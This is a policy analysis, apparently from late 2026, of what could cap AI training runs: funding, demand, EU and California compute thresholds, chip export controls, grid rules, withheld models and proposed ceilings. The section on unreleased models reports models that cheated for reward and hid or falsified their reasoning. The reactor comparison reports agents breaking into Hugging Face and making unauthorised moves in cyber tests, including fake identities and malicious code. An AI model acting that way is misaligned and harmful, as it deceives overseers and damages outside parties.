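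Financing could tighten earlier. AI capital spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the build-out. If this spending keeps growing by 70 percent a year and profits grow more slowly, the companies will need more money from lenders and shareholders, who must believe that future customers will pay for the investment. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that the rapid growth will continue after 2026.

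Training runs would keep getting bigger for a while even if spending stopped growing. With constant capital spending, companies would still install new chips every year, and each year's purchases would deliver 1.49 times as much computing power as the previous year's. The largest training run is also such a small part of a leading developer's costs that the developer could keep funding it by cutting something else. The main effect would come later because a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so one that investors refuse to finance in 2027 would not be available for training in 2029.

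### What satisfied demand would look like

When people have enough of something, they spend less on it as it gets cheaper, as British households did with light after 1950. If demand for AI services were satisfied, revenue would level off or fall as prices dropped, and chip owners would have to lower their rental prices to find users. If demand for larger training runs were satisfied, developers would stop increasing the size of their biggest runs even though they had the chips and money to continue.

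| Measure | If demand were satisfied | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI services | Flat or falling as services get cheaper | Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Price of renting a chip for an hour | Falling | Up about 30 percent by May 2026 |
| Developers' total computing | Flat | OpenAI's grew about fourfold in 2025 |
| Largest training run | Flat despite spare chips and money | OpenAI's largest yet in 2026 |

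Rental prices are especially informative because they rose while the supply of chips was also growing quickly, so demand for chips must have increased. None of these figures suggests that demand for AI services was close to satisfied in the first half of 2026.

The evidence on training runs is harder to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI's flagship model got smaller while the company's total computing and revenue grew, much as airlines kept adding flights after they lost interest in the A380. Chips were scarce then, so the smaller run did not meet the test of spare capacity, and OpenAI enlarged its runs again once it had more chips. An observer at the time could still reasonably have concluded that developers had all the pretraining they wanted.

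A clearer sign would be a developer with plenty of idle or cheap chips choosing a smaller run for its next flagship. Another would be customers refusing to pay extra for a much larger model, even after the developer had applied its best post-training methods. GPT-4.5 nearly fits the second case, but OpenAI had not yet worked out how to use those methods at that size. Astra's small gain on the general index may be a warning, although its large gains in science and professional tasks suggest otherwise.

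## Law and safety as limits on AI training runs

In late 2026 the leading developers had the customers and money for larger training runs, but a government could still forbid such runs. No country appears to have done so. Two major laws use the size of a training run, but only to determine which developers have extra duties. Other rules affect size indirectly by governing model releases, chip supply or data center construction.

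| What the rule controls | Example | Likely effect on the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| The run itself | None enacted | Would cap it directly |
| Release of the model | EU power to take a model off the market | Reduces what the run can earn |
| Chips | US export licences | Limits developers in some countries |
| The building and its power supply | Local moratoria, grid connection rules | Delays a site or moves it elsewhere |

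Only a rule on the run itself would resemble the 1973 limit on reactor power.

### Compute thresholds in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act sets a training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The law presumes that a model trained with more computation than this has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, online text as of July 2026). Its developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

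These duties can begin before training ends. A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it has, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Under the Act, developers are expected to know in advance that they will reach it, because they have to reserve computing capacity for such a large run. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). It does not need anyone's permission to start or finish the run.

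California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report on each new model they release and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety plan and send the state summaries of their risk assessments, including for models they use only internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

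A developer can pay the cost of a duty and carry on, which is impossible with a ceiling. The model of the best run size from the previous section shows when a duty might still shrink a run. In that model, a run of T FLOP is worth N·k·ln(T), and the developer's best choice T* costs N·k. If the developer stops at a threshold T₀ instead, it loses

N·k × [ln(T*/T₀) − 1 + T₀/T*]

The table applies this to California's threshold, assuming that 10²⁷ FLOP costs $1 billion.

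| Best size without the law | Cost of the run | Loss from stopping at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $120 million | $1.9 million |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $200 million | $39 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $1 billion | $1.4 billion |

If complying costs $5 million, a developer planning a run just above the threshold would do better to stay below it, while one planning a record run would not consider shrinking it to save that amount. Such thresholds can therefore cause some bunching among medium-sized models, but they have almost no effect on flagship models. GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, used about ten times California's threshold and a hundred times Europe's.

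### How fixed thresholds age

The European Commission chose a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify the most advanced models, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), but a fixed threshold soon covers many others. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was probably xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators would then have to supervise far more models or raise the threshold.

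Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. If they reduce the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, a developer can match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with only 10²⁵ FLOP after

ln(10)/ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years

A model that California's law covers today could therefore have an equally capable successor that falls well below the threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that existing rules are vulnerable because they rely on pretraining runs getting larger. The laws partly address this weakness. The AI Act counts all the computation used for training, California's law includes later fine-tuning, and the Commission can designate a smaller model if it is equally capable.

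Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. The threshold can rise as frontier models grow because its purpose is to decide which models need attention. A regulator trying to stop growth would keep it fixed or lower it.

### The Commission's new powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate a model and ask for access to it, including its source code. Article 93 lets it tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it from the European market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

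The maximum fine rises with revenue, so it rises quickly for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so a fine based on that year's sales could not exceed roughly $270 million. Its annualized revenue reportedly approached $45 billion by May 2026. A full year of sales at that rate would allow a fine of $1.35 billion, more than the estimated cost of Astra's final pretraining run. Losing European customers could cost a developer even more.

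But these powers mainly concern models that companies sell. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how much of the Act applies to a model that its developer uses only internally. A company could probably train a record-size model in Texas, keep it out of Europe and avoid most of the Commission's powers over it. No public evidence so far shows that either the European or the Californian law has made anyone train a smaller flagship model.

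### Data centers and the grid

Local governments can refuse permits for a data center or impose a moratorium, a temporary ban on new ones. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, found that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Even so, the record for power at a single site more than doubled each year.

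This is probably because developers can choose among hundreds of places. A moratorium in one county lowers the total only if the developer builds nothing elsewhere, and it lowers the record only if that county would have had the largest site. The size of the record run depends on the most permissive places that have enough power, not on what the average county decides.

The same displacement has happened between countries. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and did not invite applications again until 2022. Developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor, where capacity grew from about 10 MW in 2021 to several hundred within a few years. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped offering new connections around Dublin in about 2022. In December 2025 the Irish regulator allowed new connections, provided that data centers supply enough generation or storage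 to match their own demand.

Grid rules can also make large sites more flexible without making them smaller. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator cut off new users of 75 MW or more in an emergency, or make them switch to backup power. A training run can resume from its last checkpoint, so with 50 hours of interruptions a year it would lose only about 0.6 percent of its time, plus the time needed to restart. Grid operators could accept a flexible data center sooner than one that needs full power at all times, so a rule like this may speed up construction.

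### Export controls on chips

Export controls affect the size of training runs more clearly than other rules do, but only in certain countries. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by selling the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, until the United States restricted that too in 2023.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of these H800s. The model used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the computation was about

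6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is roughly a sixth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained more than two years earlier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company was short of advanced chips, not money. The comparison overstates the effect of the controls, because DeepSeek also had unusually efficient methods and might have chosen a fairly small run anyway.

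Chinese developers could still rent restricted chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely lost access to restricted chips abroad. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect, and slower releases would not necessarily mean smaller training runs.

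US export controls on chips do not limit the size of the world's largest training run, because American companies train it. They may even make it larger, since chips that cannot be sold to China are available to other buyers. But by slowing the main foreign competitor, the controls could make American developers less afraid of losing their lead if they slow down.

### Models that companies don't release

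Even without a law, developers can limit training if they decide a model is too dangerous. Mills (2026) described debate over this danger inside two companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. The report drew on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and the sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for a higher score, and the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it.

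Some of the insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. The sources were anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many of the companies' thousands of employees share their view. But neither company disputed in its reply that the problem is serious.

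Withholding a model does not shrink the training run that produced it, because the developer has already used the computation. OpenAI's Astra, for example, came from the company's largest training run. OpenAI slowed its release in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). When OpenAI released the model, it at first limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

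A developer can also have good reasons to pay for training a model it doesn't sell. In August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and said it had no plans to release the model (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). The company called it one of many exploratory models that it never meant to sell, so Model 2 is not evidence that safety concerns kept a product off the market.

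The next run may be smaller, however, if the developer expects to withhold the result. Suppose that a share s of a model's value comes from internal use and the rest from sales, and that the developer expects to release the model with probability q. In the earlier model of run size, the best run is then multiplied by

s + (1 − s) × q

| Chance of release | No value from internal use | Half the value from internal use |
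|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 |

If training compute otherwise grows fivefold a year, it recovers from a halving in about five months. A single drop in the chance of release would therefore delay the next record training run without ending growth. Growth would stop only if developers became steadily less likely to release their models or lost so much revenue that investors stopped funding them. Internal use makes a stop less likely, especially if the unreleased models speed up the company's own research.

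### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has gone further than delaying a release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

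This is the clearest public case of safety concerns affecting the start of a large run, but the delay need not make Anthropic's run smaller, and the run could be larger if more chips arrive in the meantime. If every developer waited six weeks while training compute was growing fivefold a year, the record for training compute on any given date would be about 17 percent lower than otherwise.

Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the forecaster Eli Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Both can be right, since Amodei is describing how far it sets Anthropic back and Lifland is estimating how much it benefits the world. Lifland's figure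 comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and he thinks the figure is slightly too low.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. The waiting period limits how a company uses a finished model, so it has no direct effect on the size of a training run.

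### Proposals to limit training itself

Several industry leaders now want rules that would apply to training. Amodei has proposed letting the government block both the release and the training of models that pose an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people, with the limits rising as safety measures improve and people become more capable (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Pachocki has suggested a common limit, based partly on pretraining loss, that developers would not cross until they could better monitor their models.

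Loss is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the loss per token. If one company used 1.3 times as many tokens for the same text, a loss of 0.76 would become 0.58 with no improvement in the model. That is far below the 0.68–0.70 range in which OpenAI expects new abilities. Measuring loss per character would remove most of this difference if every company tested its models on the same text.

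As algorithms improve, a ceiling on compute has very different effects from a ceiling on ability. The next table shows both ceilings starting at today's 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

| Years later | Compute ceiling: largest legal run | What that run is worth in today's FLOP | Ability ceiling: compute needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
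| 1 | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 10²⁷ | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |

If training compute is capped, runs stop growing but models keep improving as training becomes more efficient. A cap on what models are able to do would instead make the largest useful run smaller with each efficiency gain, because reaching the cap would take less compute. The Jevons paradox would lead us to expect the opposite, that efficiency gains increase compute use. A limit on pretraining loss alone would reduce run size less, because developers could move the spare compute to post-training.

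A limit on training compute is easier to check than a limit on ability, but it regulates a proxy for danger, much as the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land regulated speed as a proxy for noise. A limit on ability is closer to the danger itself but requires tests that work even on models that can recognise and game them. It is also hard for regulators to time, because a developer may not know how capable a model is until it has trained it.

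So far these are only proposals. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei wrote in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that some useful kinds of coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons. Competition law is the likely obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

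### How AI compares with reactors and supersonic flight

It was easier for the American government to limit earlier flagships because they harmed bystanders, had few operators and needed permission from a regulator that could refuse it.

| Condition | Large reactors, 1973 | Supersonic airliners, 1973 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to bystanders | Mostly feared | Sonic booms, already tested over a city | Attacks on outside companies, with little lasting damage |
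| Who builds the flagship | Four American manufacturers | One Anglo-French and one Soviet programme | A handful of developers |
| Official permission | Needed to build and to operate | Needed to carry passengers | Not needed to train a model |

AI has already affected people who never chose to use it. During testing in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into a public software project. Amodei acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much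 of the internet.

The reactor limit suggests that regulators can limit size before there is visible harm. The Atomic Energy Commission acted six years before Three Mile Island, and it needed only a short guide because utilities could not build without its permission. An AI regulator worried about a jump in the size of training runs could not stop it in the same way unless legislators first gave it that power, which they would be more likely to do after an accident.

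In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, called on the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). They did not say that it was time to slow down. Reactor manufacturers and airlines showed little similar enthusiasm for limits on their own industries.

### Whether a ceiling would hold

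The best reason to expect a ceiling on training runs to work is that frontier training is concentrated. A record run needs more than 100,000 advanced chips, and only a few companies control that many. No company can hide a data center that uses as much electricity as a large reactor produces. Inspectors could compare a company's training records with its chips and power use. Anthropic has already agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees. A government could probably enforce a ceiling on a dozen companies more easily than it enforces most environmental laws.

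Inspectors would still have to decide what counts as one run. A developer could spread training over several sites, use one model to generate data for another, or move compute from pretraining to post-training. A well-drafted law would count all of this, as the European and Californian thresholds partly do, but inspectors would need detailed access to a company's research to count it.

Competition is a more serious obstacle. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. A law that bound all American developers would remove the pressure from domestic rivals but not from foreign ones. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could freeze development alone for only about that long before losing its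 lead. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly for this reason. Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development, so the United States should pause now and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

Developers could also move to avoid a limit. A local ban on data centers is easy to escape, as Singapore's experience shows. Moving a training run out of Europe does not avoid the AI Act if the developer sells the model there, although keeping the model internal might. An American ceiling would be the hardest to avoid, because all five of the largest planned sites described earlier are in the United States and the US government also controls exports of the best chips. It could require foreign data centers to accept the same ceiling as a condition of buying those chips. That leverage will weaken if Chinese chipmakers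 catch up.

The United States was therefore best placed to impose a ceiling in late 2026, but its government showed little interest in one. Congress had mostly failed to pass AI legislation, and President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though the White House might resist. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house. Unless there is a serious accident, new duties and powers to block individual models seem more likely over the next two years than a fixed limit on the size of training runs.
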